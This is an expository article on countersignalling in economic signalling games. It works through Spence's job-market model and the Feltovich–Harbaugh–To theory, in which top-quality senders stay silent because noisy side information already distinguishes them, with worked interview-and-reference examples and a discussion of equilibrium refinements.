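# Countersignalling: why the best senders sometimes behave like the worst

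## Signalling games and the puzzle of understatement

Countersignalling is the practice of showing high quality by declining to display it. It is part of the theory of signalling games, which economists use to study situations where one party knows something about itself that another wants to know, and the second party treats the first's visible choices as evidence. Usually in these games, the higher the quality of a person, firm or product, the more money or effort goes into signalling it. Under countersignalling, this pattern fails at the top, because those of middling quality send the signal while the best, like the worst, do not.

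Scholars usually trace this work to Thorstein Veblen's 1899 analysis of conspicuous consumption. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, supplied the model that later writers build on. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To proposed a theory of countersignalling in a 1998 working paper, *Too Cool for School?*, and published the finished account under the same title in the *RAND Journal of Economics* in 2002.

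### Spence's job market

An employer cannot see how productive an applicant is when hiring, but the applicant knows. In a signalling game, the applicant is the *sender*, the employer is the *receiver*, and the applicant's productivity is the sender's *type*. A *signal* is something the sender chooses and the receiver observes, in this case a level of education.

The employer starts from a *prior*, the share of each type in the population, and revises it by Bayes' rule after seeing the signal. Suppose thirty productive and thirty unproductive people apply, and that all thirty productive applicants and ten of the unproductive ones hold a diploma. Before checking for diplomas, the employer should put the chance that an applicant is productive at one half. That chance rises to three quarters for the forty applicants with diplomas and falls to zero for the twenty without.

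Spence's example has two groups of workers. Each Group I worker produces 1 and each Group II worker produces 2. Education doesn't make either group more productive, but it is easier for Group II. Counting time and effort as well as money, *y* units of education cost a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker *y*/2. The employer pays each applicant what it expects them to produce. If it believes that anyone with at least 1.5 units belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I, it will pay 2 to anyone who reaches 1.5 and 1 to anyone who doesn't. Applicants then have no reason to choose any amount of education other than zero or 1.5.

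| | Cost of 1.5 units | Net pay with no education | Net pay with 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Group II | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

Group I workers skip the schooling and Group II workers pay for it, so the employer's beliefs about both groups prove correct. Spence calls such beliefs self-confirming, and an equilibrium is a set of beliefs and choices that keep confirming each other in this way. Any threshold *k* between 1 and 2 sorts the workers just as 1.5 does, because Group I skips the schooling if 1 > 2 − *k* and Group II gets it if 2 − *k*/2 > 1. A higher threshold within this range costs Group II more without sorting the workers any better.

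In a *separating equilibrium*, each type sends a different signal, so the signal reveals the type. Many such equilibria are possible, but economists pay most attention to the one in which each type signals no more than it must to separate itself, called the *least-cost separating equilibrium* or Riley equilibrium. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, constructs it starting with the lowest type, which does what it would do if everyone knew its type. The next type signals just enough that the lowest type would not gain by copying it, and so on up the scale.

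Types *pool* when they send the same signal, so the receiver cannot use it to tell them apart. Pooling is possible in Spence's market with the same numbers. Suppose half the workers belong to each group, and the employer treats anyone with less than 1.5 units of education as an average applicant, worth 1.5. A Group II worker who got 1.5 units of education would net 1.25, which is less than the 1.5 available without it. Nobody signals and everybody earns 1.5, which is more than either group netted when the types separated.

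Another kind of pooling is more perverse. Suppose the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with 0.4 units of education and assumes that anyone with less belongs to Group I, whose wage is 1. Both groups then get 0.4 units, because after the cost of education Group I keeps 1.1 and Group II keeps 1.3. Education no longer distinguishes the groups, and since no applicant has less than 0.4 units, the employer never gets to test its belief about those who do.

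The standard solution concept, *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*, allows for cases like this. Each type of sender must choose the signal that serves it best, given how the receiver will respond. The receiver must respond as well as it can given its beliefs, and those beliefs must follow from Bayes' rule for every signal that some type sends. Bayes' rule doesn't determine the receiver's beliefs after a signal that no type sends, so the response to such a signal need only be optimal under some belief.

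Employers' beliefs about unexpected behaviour can determine whether an equilibrium survives. In a textbook version of Spence's model in Rasmusen's *Signalling* (2005), workers are worth 2 or 5.5 in equal numbers. All of them can go without education at a wage of 3.75, so long as employers think an unexpected graduate is as likely to be a bad worker as a good one. If employers instead take the graduate to be a good worker, this equilibrium fails, because a good worker can get educated and earn about 4.05 after the cost of education.

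### Why signals normally rise with quality

Separation in Spence's market rests on one assumption about costs. If education cost both groups the same, whatever tempted Group II would tempt Group I as well. The general form of the assumption is the *single-crossing property*: an increase in the signal costs a higher type less than it costs a lower type. (The name comes from the diagrams, in which the indifference curves of two types cross only once.)

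The property implies that a high type never sends a smaller signal than a medium type does. Write *R*(*s*) for the reward the receiver gives to signal *s*. If a medium type chooses a large signal over a small one, the extra reward, *R*(large) − *R*(small), must at least cover its extra cost. A high type would get the same extra reward at a lower extra cost, so it strictly prefers the large signal to the small one and will not send the small one.

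Kreps and Sobel (1994) state in *Signalling* that when single crossing holds, no type sends a smaller signal than a type below it, however many types there are. Pooling can still occur, but only among neighbouring types. Low types may pool with medium types, medium with high, or all three together, but low and high types cannot pool while medium types send a different signal.

The argument assumes that the reward *R*(*s*) depends only on the signal, so every type that sends *s* can expect the same treatment. This is true in Spence's market because the employer has no other information about the worker.

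### When the signal is free

A seller can sometimes prove quality at no cost, by showing a certificate that any buyer can check. Because the seller cannot lie, buyers don't need differences in signalling costs to tell good sellers from bad ones. Theory predicts even more openness in this case than in Spence's market.

Suppose four sellers have goods worth 40, 60, 80 and 100. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay the average, 70, so the seller with the best goods shows a certificate proving their value and gets 100. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has one of the other three goods, which are worth 60 on average, so the seller at 80 does better to disclose. That lowers the average to 50, and the seller at 60 discloses too. Only the seller at 40 is left, and buyers can now infer the value of her goods from her silence. Economists call this *unravelling*; CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence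 is Safest* (2018) cites a 1981 paper by Milgrom for the argument. Unravelling is the benchmark for voluntary disclosure, though it can fail, for instance when buyers have other information about the seller.

Models of costly signalling and of free disclosure thus both predict that if any senders hold back, it will be those of the lowest quality.

### The puzzle and the definition

Feltovich and colleagues open their article with everyday cases that do not fit the standard signalling model. The newly rich flaunt their money, while old families find the display vulgar. Mediocre students answer the teacher's easy questions, but the best students would be embarrassed to. A person of average reputation rebuts an accusation that a highly respected person would not dignify with a reply. Their 1998 working paper also gives a commercial example, in which goods of moderate quality are advertised heavily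 and the best rely on their reputation.

These are anecdotes, and some could have more ordinary explanations (an old family may just have different tastes, and a good student may be bored). But in all of them the signal first rises and then falls as quality goes up, which single crossing appears to rule out.

Feltovich and colleagues define a *countersignalling equilibrium* as a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which the signal is strictly non-monotonic in type, meaning that it rises over one part of the quality scale and falls over another. With three types, the only possible pattern in their model is that medium types send the larger signal while low and high types pool on a smaller one. In the simplest case, low and high types send no signal at all.

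*Costly Signalling in DAOs* (2024), a paper on decentralised autonomous organisations (bodies that run largely on blockchain software), loosely calls these outcomes "nonmonotonic separating equilibria". They are non-monotonic equilibria, but they are not separating in the sense used above, because the high types do exactly what the low types do, and a receiver who saw only the signal could not tell them apart.

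The receiver must therefore have other evidence about the sender, and this makes countersignalling possible despite the single-crossing argument. People judge wealth by occupation and family background as well as by spending, and employers read references. This *side information* is imperfect, and the sender does not know exactly what it contains, but a high type can expect it to be favourable and a medium type cannot count on that. High types who stay silent are therefore rewarded better, on average, than medium types who do the same. This breaks the argument's premise that every sender of a given signal can expect the same treatment, so signals need not rise with quality. Single crossing itself can still hold. In the three-type model, high types have the lowest signalling costs and still decline to signal.

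In a countersignalling equilibrium, sending the signal harms a high type. Receivers have learned that the signal comes from medium types, so they take a high type who sends it for a medium one. Thrift is also a good reason for understatement, but a different one. A famous surgeon leaves her diplomas out of the waiting room because her patients already know how good she is and framing costs money. When everyone already knows a sender's quality, a signal is redundant, and she loses only what she spends on it.

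If the signal is free, or even mildly enjoyable, the thrifty sender has no reason to hold back, but the countersignaller may still do so. Feltovich and colleagues show that high types can refuse a signal they would happily send if everyone already knew their quality. They have in mind roughly the case of a student who likes studying but neglects it for the sake of appearances. How often real understatement is countersignalling rather than thrift is an empirical question.

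### Two meanings of "noisy"

Writers on signalling use the word "noisy" for two quite different set-ups, and only one of them produces countersignalling in the way just described.

In some models the signal gets garbled. Jeitschko and Normann (2009), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, give the example of a student whose grades are meant to show ability. The student may have a bad day in the exam, or the employer may not know whether the courses were hard. They credit the first such model to Matthews and Mirman, who in 1983 studied a monopolist whose output can be observed only through a market price that random demand also affects.

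Garbling tends to encourage signalling. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) find in *Noisy signaling* that as noise increases, high types who want to stand apart must spend more to do it, and the participants in their experiment did spend more. Garbling alone would not make high types signal as little as low types, because the chance of a misreading is the same for every type that takes a given action. Expected rewards still depend only on the action, so the single-crossing argument still holds.

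In other models the receiver sees the signal perfectly and also has noisy information about the sender's type. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017), for example, studies a version of Spence's job market in which firms have direct but imperfect information about the workers. The main model of countersignalling is of this kind.

What the sender knows about the side information matters as much as its quality. If the applicant and employer had both read the reference before the interview, the employer would start from a different prior, but the game would still be Spence's, with the usual result. Feltovich and colleagues therefore need to assume that the sender chooses a signal without knowing what the receiver has heard. They consider this a mild assumption because, however much the two sides know in common, the sender never sees all of the receiver's information.

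## How noisy side information makes high types join low types

### A job interview with a reference

Feltovich and colleagues explain their theory with a job applicant who must decide whether to mention her school grades in an interview. The school had lax standards, so medium and high types both got good grades and only low types did badly. Medium and high types can safely mention good grades, but a low type would have to lie and the interviewer might catch her. The interviewer will also get side information, a reference from the applicant's former boss. The applicant knows the reference is coming but not whether it is good.

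Low types produce 400, medium types 700 and high types 900, and there are as many low types as high types. The interviewer pays each applicant what he expects her to produce. In the simplest version of the example, the boss always gives high types a good reference and low types a bad one, and medium types are equally likely to get either.

Without a reference, medium and high types would both mention their grades, since this costs them nothing and sets them apart from low types. The reference makes another outcome possible. If the interviewer believes that only medium types mention their grades, he pays 700 to anyone who does, whatever the reference says, because medium types can get either kind. He assumes that an applicant who doesn't mention her grades is either low or high, and uses the reference to decide which. He pays her 900 if it is good and 400 if it is bad.

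A medium type gets 700 for certain if she mentions her grades. If she keeps quiet, the interviewer is equally likely to take her for a high type or a low type, so she can expect (900 + 400)/2 = 650 and does better by speaking up. A high type can count on a good reference, so she gets 900 by keeping quiet and would get only 700 by mentioning her grades. A low type gets 400 by keeping quiet. Lying about her grades would get her 700 minus the cost of the lie, so she stays honest as long as that cost is at least 300.

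All three types therefore do what the interviewer expects of them, and this is a countersignalling equilibrium. High and low types both keep quiet in the interview, but the interviewer never confuses them. A medium type who kept quiet would risk being paid as a low type. A high type runs no such risk, which is why Feltovich and colleagues read her silence as a sign of confidence.

The example also works if sending the signal carries a cost or a bonus. Medium types gain 50 by mentioning their grades, so they would do it at any cost up to 50. High types lose 200 by mentioning theirs, so they would keep quiet even for a bonus of up to 200. The example can therefore also cover the decision to earn good grades, including that of an able student who likes studying but neglects it for appearances.

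Making a signal harder to send can lead high types to start sending it. If the school raised its standards so much that medium types stopped earning good grades, medium types would be silent too. High types could then no longer set themselves apart from medium types by staying silent, so they would have to start signalling. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that a harder assignment can likewise "challenge" able students to complete it when they would have disdained an easier one.

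### When the reference can be wrong

Perfect references are a simplifying assumption, since bosses make mistakes and do favours. Feltovich and colleagues also work out a version in which a quarter of low types get a good reference and a quarter of high types get a bad one.

A silent applicant with a bad reference is now a low type with probability 3/4 and a high type with probability 1/4. The interviewer pays her (3/4 × 400) + (1/4 × 900) = 525. By the same reasoning, he pays 775 to a silent applicant with a good reference. Each type's expected pay from silence depends on how often she gets each kind of reference.

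| Type | Chance of a good reference | Average pay if silent | Pay if she mentions good grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 587.5 | 700 minus the cost of lying |
| Medium | 50% | 650 | 700 |
| High | 75% | 712.5 | 700 |

The averages in the third column are *pool payoffs*, the estimates that each type can expect if she joins the silent group. The equilibrium still holds, but only narrowly, because high types now gain 12.5 by keeping quiet, compared with 200 when references were perfect. One high type in four ends up with 525 and has reason to regret her choice. Low types are easier to deter from lying because silence is worth more to them than before, so a lying cost of 112.5 is enough.

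The same arithmetic works for any error rate, and the thresholds that follow are calculations from the example, not results in the article. Let *e* be the chance that the boss gives a high type a bad reference or a low type a good one. The interviewer pays a silent applicant 900 − 500*e* after a good reference and 400 + 500*e* after a bad one. A high type gets the first with probability 1 − *e* and the second with probability *e*, so her pool payoff is

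(1 − *e*)(900 − 500*e*) + *e*(400 + 500*e*) = 900 − 1000*e*(1 − *e*).

With a free signal, she keeps quiet only if this is at least 700, so *e*(1 − *e*) can be at most 0.2. The equilibrium therefore fails once the error rate passes about 27.6%. If mentioning her grades cost her something, she would keep quiet even with less accurate references. At a cost of 25, for instance, the limit rises to about 34%.

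The equilibrium also depends on how often medium types get good references. Suppose references are again perfect for low and high types, and a medium type gets a good one with probability *p*. Silence is then worth 400 + 500*p* to her, which is more than 700 if *p* is above 60%. In that case medium types prefer to stay silent, and the equilibrium fails because nobody sends the signal. All of this assumes that applicants care only about their average pay. A medium type who disliked risk would still mention her grades at values of *p* somewhat above 60%.

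The mix of low and high types matters a lot when a quarter of the references are wrong, but not when references are perfect, because a perfect reference is enough to show whether a silent applicant is a low or high type. If high types were twice as common as low types, the interviewer would think well enough of silent applicants that a medium type could expect about 714 by staying silent, so she would stop mentioning her grades. If low types were twice as common as high types, a high type could expect only about 643 by staying silent, so she would start mentioning her grades.

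With equal numbers of low and high types and a quarter of the references wrong, the equilibrium exists only if medium types' productivity falls in a narrow range, between 650 and 712.5. An earlier version of the example, in the 1998 working paper by Feltovich and colleagues, has productivities of 100, 600 and 900. At the same error rate, its high types get exactly 600 whether they speak or not.

Feltovich and colleagues nevertheless remark that, depending on the numbers, even a little side information can upset the usual rule that signals rise with type. The arithmetic supports this. If medium types produced 651, just above the halfway point between low and high, high types would not mention their grades even if references were wrong 46% of the time. But medium types would then gain only 1 by mentioning theirs, so even a very small cost would stop them.

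### The general model

In an interview the applicant either mentions her grades or doesn't. Many signals, such as the price of a car, come in degrees, and the general model allows for that. Chance first picks the sender's type, which is L, M or H with probabilities *f*(L), *f*(M) and *f*(H). The letters also stand for the qualities, so L < M < H. The sender learns her type and chooses a signal *s*, zero or any positive amount. The receiver then sees the signal and a piece of side information *x*, and pays the sender her expected quality.

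A signal *s* costs a sender of type *q* an amount *c*(*s*, *q*), and sending no signal costs nothing. The cost rises with the signal, at least as steeply for large signals as for small ones, and is lower for higher types. The single-crossing property also holds, and the model is standard up to this point.

What Feltovich and colleagues add is *x*. A sender of type *q* generates the side information *x* with probability *g*(*x* | *q*). Both sides know these probabilities, but the sender does not know which *x* the receiver will see, and her signal has no influence on it. Any *x* is possible for any type, so no single piece of evidence is conclusive. (The perfect references in the simple example break this last rule, while the references with 25% errors obey it.)

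Suppose now that low and high types send the same signal and medium types a different one. On seeing the shared signal and *x*, the receiver estimates the sender's quality by Bayes' rule:

*E*(*x*) = [L × *f*(L)*g*(*x* | L) + H × *f*(H)*g*(*x* | H)] / [*f*(L)*g*(*x* | L) + *f*(H)*g*(*x* | H)].

The pool payoff of a type-*q* sender is the average of these estimates, weighted by how likely she is to generate each *x*:

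*P*(*q*) = the sum, over every possible *x*, of *g*(*x* | *q*) × *E*(*x*).

If *x* is continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The quality M does not appear in *E*(*x*) because the receiver expects no medium types in the pool. If a medium type joins it, the receiver will take them for some mixture of low and high. Feltovich and colleagues call the side information informative if pool payoffs rise with type, so that *P*(L) < *P*(M) < *P*(H). This holds if better evidence always points more strongly towards higher types, a condition statisticians call the monotone likelihood ratio property.

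In the simplest countersignalling equilibrium, low and high types send nothing and medium types send some signal *s*. It has to meet three conditions:

- Low types prefer the pool to imitating medium types: *P*(L) ≥ M − *c*(*s*, L).
- Medium types prefer signalling to joining the pool: M − *c*(*s*, M) ≥ *P*(M).
- High types prefer the pool to passing for medium types: *P*(H) ≥ M − *c*(*s*, H).

Feltovich and colleagues prove in their Lemma A1 that a countersignalling equilibrium exists if and only if some signal meets conditions of this kind. Their version also lets low and high types share a small positive signal, as long as low types prefer sending it to sending nothing and being recognized as low. To rule out other signals, the proof assumes that the receiver attributes every unexpected signal to a low type, a belief that is questionable under stricter tests of equilibrium. Ordinary separating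 equilibria also always exist, whatever the side information, because a receiver who can infer the sender's type from the signal doesn't need *x*.

The first condition sets a minimum for the medium types' signal and the second sets a maximum, but the minimum may exceed the maximum. For the references with 25% errors, suppose that each unit of some signal costs a low type 1 and a medium type 0.4. Imitating a medium type would raise a low type's pay by 112.5, so the signal must be at least 112.5 units. Medium types gain 50 by signalling and will send up to 125 units, so any signal between 112.5 and 125 units supports the equilibrium. If the signal cost medium types 0.5 a unit, however, they would have to spend 56.25 to keep low types from copying them. That is more than the 50 they gain, so they would rather join the pool, and the equilibrium disappears even though high types would still be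 content to stay silent.

### Why high types have the least to gain

The gain from signalling is M − *P*(*q*), where M is what the medium types' signal earns and *P*(*q*) is what the pool is worth to type *q*. In Spence's market this gain is the same for every type, so a high type signals whenever a medium type does.

Side information makes the gain from signalling smaller for higher types. In the interview with 25% errors, mentioning good grades is worth 112.5 to a low type before the cost of lying, 50 to a medium type and −12.5 to a high type. The 1998 working paper calls this decline "crucial", because the cost of signalling is also lower for higher types and would otherwise push high types towards the larger signal.

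A theorem in *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) helps to explain the decline. When two people have different estimates of something and expect to see new evidence, each expects it, under fairly mild conditions, to move the other's estimate towards her own, and expects better evidence to move it further. The interviewer values a silent applicant at 650 before he reads the reference. A high type knows that she is worth 900 and expects the reference to raise his estimate, to 712.5 on average if a quarter of references are wrong and to 900 if none are. A low type expects the reference to lower it. Better evidence therefore widens the gap between their pool payoffs.

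Countersignalling depends on how fast the gain from signalling and its cost fall as the sender's type rises. Medium types signal and low types don't, so from low to medium the cost must fall by at least as much as the gain. High types don't signal either, so from medium to high the gain must fall by at least as much as the cost. Side information should therefore do little to distinguish medium types from low ones, to meet the first condition, but a lot to raise high types above medium ones, to meet the second.

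Feltovich and colleagues formalize this in two results. Under their Proposition 2, a countersignalling equilibrium exists if the pool payoffs of low and medium types are small enough and that of high types is large enough. When low and medium types expect nearly the same payoff from the pool, they gain nearly the same amount from signalling, and single crossing then guarantees that some signal is worth sending for medium types but not for low types. When the high types' pool payoff is close to H, they prefer it to being worth M.

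Proposition 3 turns these requirements on payoffs into requirements on the evidence. The equilibrium exists if low and medium types generate sufficiently similar evidence and low and high types generate evidence that hardly overlaps. Neither result quantifies "sufficiently", and Proposition 3 is stricter than necessary. In the interview, a medium type's chance of a good reference is halfway between a low type's and a high type's, so her evidence is not especially close to a low type's, but the equilibrium still exists.

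The two propositions imply that evidence picking out the excellent supports countersignalling better than evidence picking out the incompetent. A prize that only high types win would support it, because medium types without the prize would look like low types unless they signalled, while prizewinners would not need to signal. A background check that only low types fail would undermine it. Medium types would pass along with high types, and if the receiver assumed that everyone who passed and stayed silent was a high type, medium types would stay silent too. The two kinds of evidence could be equally accurate, in that neither ever picks out someone of the wrong type.

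Daley and Green (2014), in *Market signaling with grades*, find a related condition in a model where receivers see both a costly signal and a noisy grade. Roughly, grades change the predictions of the standard theory only if they are informative enough relative to how much the cost of extra signalling differs between types. With two types, they predict full or partial pooling. A signal cannot rise and then fall across only two types, so countersignalling requires at least three.

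Kartik and colleagues find a condition under which higher types remain more willing to signal, however good the side information is. Their sender is uncertain of her own quality, and her type *t* is the probability that she is productive. The condition is that the cost of a little more signalling falls with *t* at a proportional rate of at least 1/(1 − *t*). At *t* = 0.5 the rate is 2, so the condition requires extra signalling to cost about 2% less for a sender whose type is 0.01 higher. At *t* = 0.9 it must cost her about 10% less, and the required reduction keeps growing as *t* approaches 1.

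When that condition holds, better side information lowers signalling costs for every type in the least-cost separating equilibrium, and the signal still rises with quality. A sender gains less by exaggerating to a well-informed receiver, who will probably correct the error. People may therefore signal less when others know more about them, even if no one is countersignalling. To identify countersignalling, one has to find that the best senders signal less than the middling ones.

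The term "single crossing" is used in two senses here. Feltovich and colleagues apply it to the cost of signalling, and in their model it holds. Chen, Ishida and Suen (2020), in *Signaling under Double-Crossing Preferences*, apply it to the sender's preferences over gains and costs together, and in that sense side information can make it fail. In their example, a worker takes a pass-or-fail test. If she passes, she is promoted at a fixed salary, and her reputation no longer matters. If she fails, she loses her job, and her pay elsewhere depends on her reputation. Signalling improves her reputation, which helps her only if she fails, and abler workers are less likely to fail.

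Suppose one worker has an 80% chance of failing, and another, twice as able, has a 60% chance. If we set the formula's other constants to convenient values, we can calculate how much extra reputation each worker would need, per unit of extra signalling, to signal slightly more. At a signal of 0, the abler worker needs 0.83 and the less able one 1.25, so the abler worker is more willing to signal. At a signal of 1, both need 2.5. At a signal of 2, the abler worker needs 4.17 and the less able one 3.75, so the less able worker is more willing. Chen and colleagues call preferences double-crossing when higher types are more willing than lower types to increase a small signal but less willing to increase a large one.

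### If the applicant knew her reference

Silence sets high types apart only if medium types are afraid to keep quiet, and they are afraid because they don't know what the boss wrote. Suppose a quarter of references are still wrong, but every applicant reads hers before the interview. If the interviewer kept pay the same, a medium type with a good reference would keep quiet and earn 775 instead of 700. A high type with a bad reference would mention her grades, since silence would earn her only 525. Whether an applicant kept quiet would depend on her reference, not her type, so the interviewer would be wrong to believe that only medium types mention their grades.

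No other beliefs would restore the equilibrium. Once both sides know the reference, applicants with good references and applicants with bad references are in effect playing separate games. Each is an ordinary Spence game with its own starting mix of types, and high types don't signal less than medium types in either.

More often the two sides share only some of the evidence, and the part that the sender cannot see serves as *x*. Feltovich and colleagues point out that the same type of person might then signal in one setting and countersignal in another, depending on what everyone already knows about her. In the interview, shared good news could in effect make high types twice as common as low types. Medium types would then be tempted to keep quiet, as calculated above, and the equilibrium would fail. Shared bad news could also break the equilibrium by making high types so rare that they would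 change their behaviour.

### Patterns the model rules out

In equilibrium, high types cannot have a small signal of their own that takes less effort than the medium types' signal but differs from what low types do. The receiver would recognise it as coming from high types and pay H to anyone who sent it, whatever the side information. Medium types would then copy it, since it would bring them more pay for less effort. High types can signal less than medium types only by joining the low types, because only then does a medium type who copies them risk being taken for a low type.

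The reverse pattern, in which low and high types send the larger signal and only medium types stay quiet, is also impossible. Low types would send the larger signal only if pooling with high types gave them enough more than M to cover its cost. But informative side information makes the pool worth more to a medium type than to a low type, and single crossing means the larger signal costs the medium type less. So if low types gained from signalling, medium types would gain more and would signal too.

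If *C*(*q*) is the extra cost of the larger signal to type *q*, low types will send it only if *P*(L) − M ≥ *C*(L), and medium types will decline it only if *P*(M) − M ≤ *C*(M). Since *C*(L) > *C*(M), both conditions can hold only if *P*(L) > *P*(M), which contradicts the assumption that pool payoffs rise with type.

In the interview example, low types can gain from joining the pool if medium types produce 500 instead of 700. With a quarter of references wrong, joining raises a low type's expected pay from 500 to 587.5 and a medium type's from 500 to 650. A low type would therefore pay up to 87.5 to join, and a medium type, for whom the signal costs less, would pay up to 150.

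## Which equilibrium to expect, and who gains from it

Ordinary separation remains possible however good the side information is, so a countersignalling equilibrium in the general model is never the only equilibrium. To predict countersignalling, a theorist needs some reason to expect it instead of ordinary separation.

Economists often choose between equilibria by asking what a receiver should infer from a signal that no sender uses in equilibrium. Their best-known test is the Intuitive Criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (Zeng, 2025) breaks it into two steps. The first identifies the types that could gain from sending the unexpected signal if the receiver reacted as favourably as any belief allows. The second assumes that the receiver attributes the signal only to those types, but reacts as unfavourably as that restriction allows. The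 equilibrium fails if some type would still gain.

In the interview with perfect references, this test can reject the conventional outcome, in which medium and high types both mention their grades. Suppose half of all applicants are medium types. Among those who mention good grades, an applicant with a good reference is equally likely to be a medium or a high type, and so earns 800. An applicant with a bad reference must be a medium type, and so earns 700. High types therefore earn 800, and medium types earn 750 on average.

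An applicant might keep quiet and turn out to have a good reference. A medium type had no reason to try this, since silence was worth at most 650 to her on average. A high type would gain, so the interviewer should take the applicant for a high type and pay her 900. High types then stop mentioning their grades, and the conventional outcome breaks down. Feltovich and colleagues make this argument in their 1998 working paper, but it fails once references can be wrong, because some silent low types then have good references and silence with a good reference is no longer unexpected.

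### A signal that comes in degrees

If the signal can vary in size, then instead of joining the low types, high types could send a signal too large for medium types to copy.

Suppose each unit of some signal costs a low type 1, a medium type 0.2 and a high type 0.1. Their qualities are still 400, 700 and 900. Low and high types are equally common, and one in ten references is wrong for each of these two types. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not results from the article.

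In the least-cost separating equilibrium, low types send nothing and earn 400. Medium types send 300 units, because a low type who copied them would get 700 − 300 = 400 and gain nothing. Medium types keep 640 after costs. High types send 1,300 units, just enough to deter medium types from copying them, and keep 770. The formulas in the 1998 working paper also allow separating equilibria in which medium types send more than 300 units, up to 1,500.

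In the countersignalling equilibrium, a silent applicant gets 850 with a good reference and 450 with a bad one. On average, staying silent is worth 490 to a low type, 650 to a medium type and 810 to a high type. Low types now have more to lose by signalling, so a signal of 210 units is enough to stop them copying medium types. Medium types keep 658 after signalling, slightly more than the 650 they would get by staying silent. A high type who copied them would keep 679, less than the 810 from staying silent.

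To gain by deviating, a high type would need a signal that medium types would never send, even to pass for high types. Medium types already earn 658, so the signal must exceed 1,210 units, where 900 − 0.2 × 1,210 = 658. It would cost her at least 121 and leave her with at most 779, less than the 810 she already earns. A smaller signal wouldn't help, because the interviewer could still attribute it to a medium type. The equilibrium therefore passes the Intuitive Criterion.

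Less accurate references change the verdict.

| Equilibrium | Low | Medium | High | High type who breaks away | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-cost separation | 400 | 640 | 770 | | |
| Countersignalling, 10% errors | 490 | 658 | 810 | 779 | Yes |
| Countersignalling, 15% errors | 527.5 | 665.5 | 772.5 | 782.75 | No |
| Countersignalling, 25% errors | 587.5 | 677.5 | 712.5 | 788.75 | No |

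At an error rate of 25%, the equilibrium still exists, since no type gains by copying another. But a high type who sent slightly more than 1,112.5 units would convince the interviewer that she is a high type and keep almost 788.75, compared with the 712.5 she gets by staying silent. Below an error rate of about 13.7%, she does better by staying silent.

Feltovich and colleagues explain why side information helps sustain pooling. In a standard two-type model, a high type in the pool looks just like a low type, so she always wants to leave. Side information already sets her partly apart, so she gains less by leaving. It also makes the pool worse for low types, so they would send larger signals to escape it, and she would have to send an even larger one to distinguish herself.

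### A stricter test

Many economists prefer a test called D1. Under D1, as defined in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026), the receiver must rule out a type if every reaction that would let that type at least break even would make another type strictly better off. Zeng points out that in Spence's model with three or more types, several outcomes survive the Intuitive Criterion, but only least-cost separation survives D1.

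Countersignalling can also survive the D1 criterion. Feltovich and colleagues report that the cut-off is the same as under the Intuitive Criterion, so in the 10% case silence must be worth at least 779 to high types. They also argue that the standard tests cannot eliminate separation, because separating equilibria don't depend on the side information. Daley and Green, however, find that separating equilibria fail tests of this kind when grades are informative enough.

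The example suggests how the two claims can be reconciled. Suppose applicants are separating, 10% of references are wrong, and one applicant sends 1,200 units instead of the high types' 1,300. The interviewer first judges her by the signal and then updates that judgement using the reference. A high type would gain from the smaller signal if the interviewer, before reading the reference, put the chance that she was a medium type below about 5.4%. A medium type would gain only if he put it below about 4.1%, because her reference is more likely to increase his doubts. High types therefore gain under a wider range of beliefs, so under D1 the interviewer attributes the signal to them, and separation fails.

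With 25% errors, the two limits are about 5.1% and 7.9%. Medium types are now easier to tempt into sending the smaller signal, so the interviewer can attribute it to them, and high types have no reason to send it.

Feltovich and colleagues use a looser definition of equilibrium. After an unexpected signal, the interviewer may hold one belief if the reference is good and an unrelated belief if it is bad. Some of the interviewer's possible reactions then tempt medium types but not high types, so D1 can no longer reject separation. The stricter definition seems more natural, since an interviewer who knows how accurate references are should use that knowledge whatever the signal. Under it, D1 favours countersignalling in the 10% case.

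### Who gains

All senders can be better off when the best of them do not signal. According to Proposition 4 of Feltovich and colleagues, every type of sender is strictly better off in the countersignalling equilibrium with the smallest signals than in any separating equilibrium, provided that this countersignalling equilibrium passes the Intuitive Criterion.

Low types gain because they share a pool with high types, and medium types gain because low types, being better off, are easier to deter from copying them. High types must gain too if the equilibrium passes the test. Suppose they did no better than under least-cost separation. A high type could then send the signal she would have sent under separation, or a slightly weaker one. Medium types earn more than they did under separation, so they wouldn't copy her, and the receiver would have to recognise her as a high type. She would gain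 by doing this, so the equilibrium would fail the test.

The converse is false, because the equilibrium can fail even when all three types would do better in it than under separation. This happens at an error rate of 15%, where high types would gain only 2.5.

The overall gain comes entirely from lower signalling costs. In the 10% case, high types earn 90 less than they are worth but no longer spend 130 on signalling. Low types receive the 90. Medium types spend 42 instead of 60.

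Receivers in the model neither gain nor lose, because they care only about averages and pay what they expect each sender to be worth. Real employers may need to know more than a group's average. One in ten of the silent applicants has a misleading reference, which matters to an employer who dislikes risk or wants the ablest people in the hardest jobs. Such an employer might learn more if references did not exist, since applicants would then have to distinguish themselves by signalling. Feltovich and colleagues acknowledge that these losses could outweigh what senders save.

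They also note that separation can waste resources on too much signalling, while countersignalling can leave worthwhile things undone, as when an able student neglects her studies to keep up appearances.

### Doubts about the Intuitive Criterion

Joseph Stiglitz raised an objection to the Intuitive Criterion that Cho and Kreps reported in their own paper. Zeng illustrates it with a market in which workers produce 1 or 2, and a unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the others 0.5. Suppose only one worker in ten is less productive. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.9, whereas least-cost separation leaves the less productive workers with 1 and the others with 1.5 after education costs. The Intuitive Criterion still rejects the first outcome, because a productive worker could get 0.15 units of education and keep up to 1.925, while a less productive worker who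 did the same would keep at most 1.85.

Stiglitz argues that this outcome would not last. If firms expected productive workers to get 0.15 units, they would pay only 1 to anyone without education. The less productive workers would then get 0.15 units too, firms would cut the wage at that level to 1.9, and the productive workers would have spent their money for nothing.

Kellogg Insight's *the surprising importance of grades*, an article on Daley and Green's work, describes a related oddity in earlier models, where a seller whom buyers were 99.9% sure about would spend as much on signalling as one with a much worse reputation. When buyers also see grades, a good reputation reduces the need to signal.

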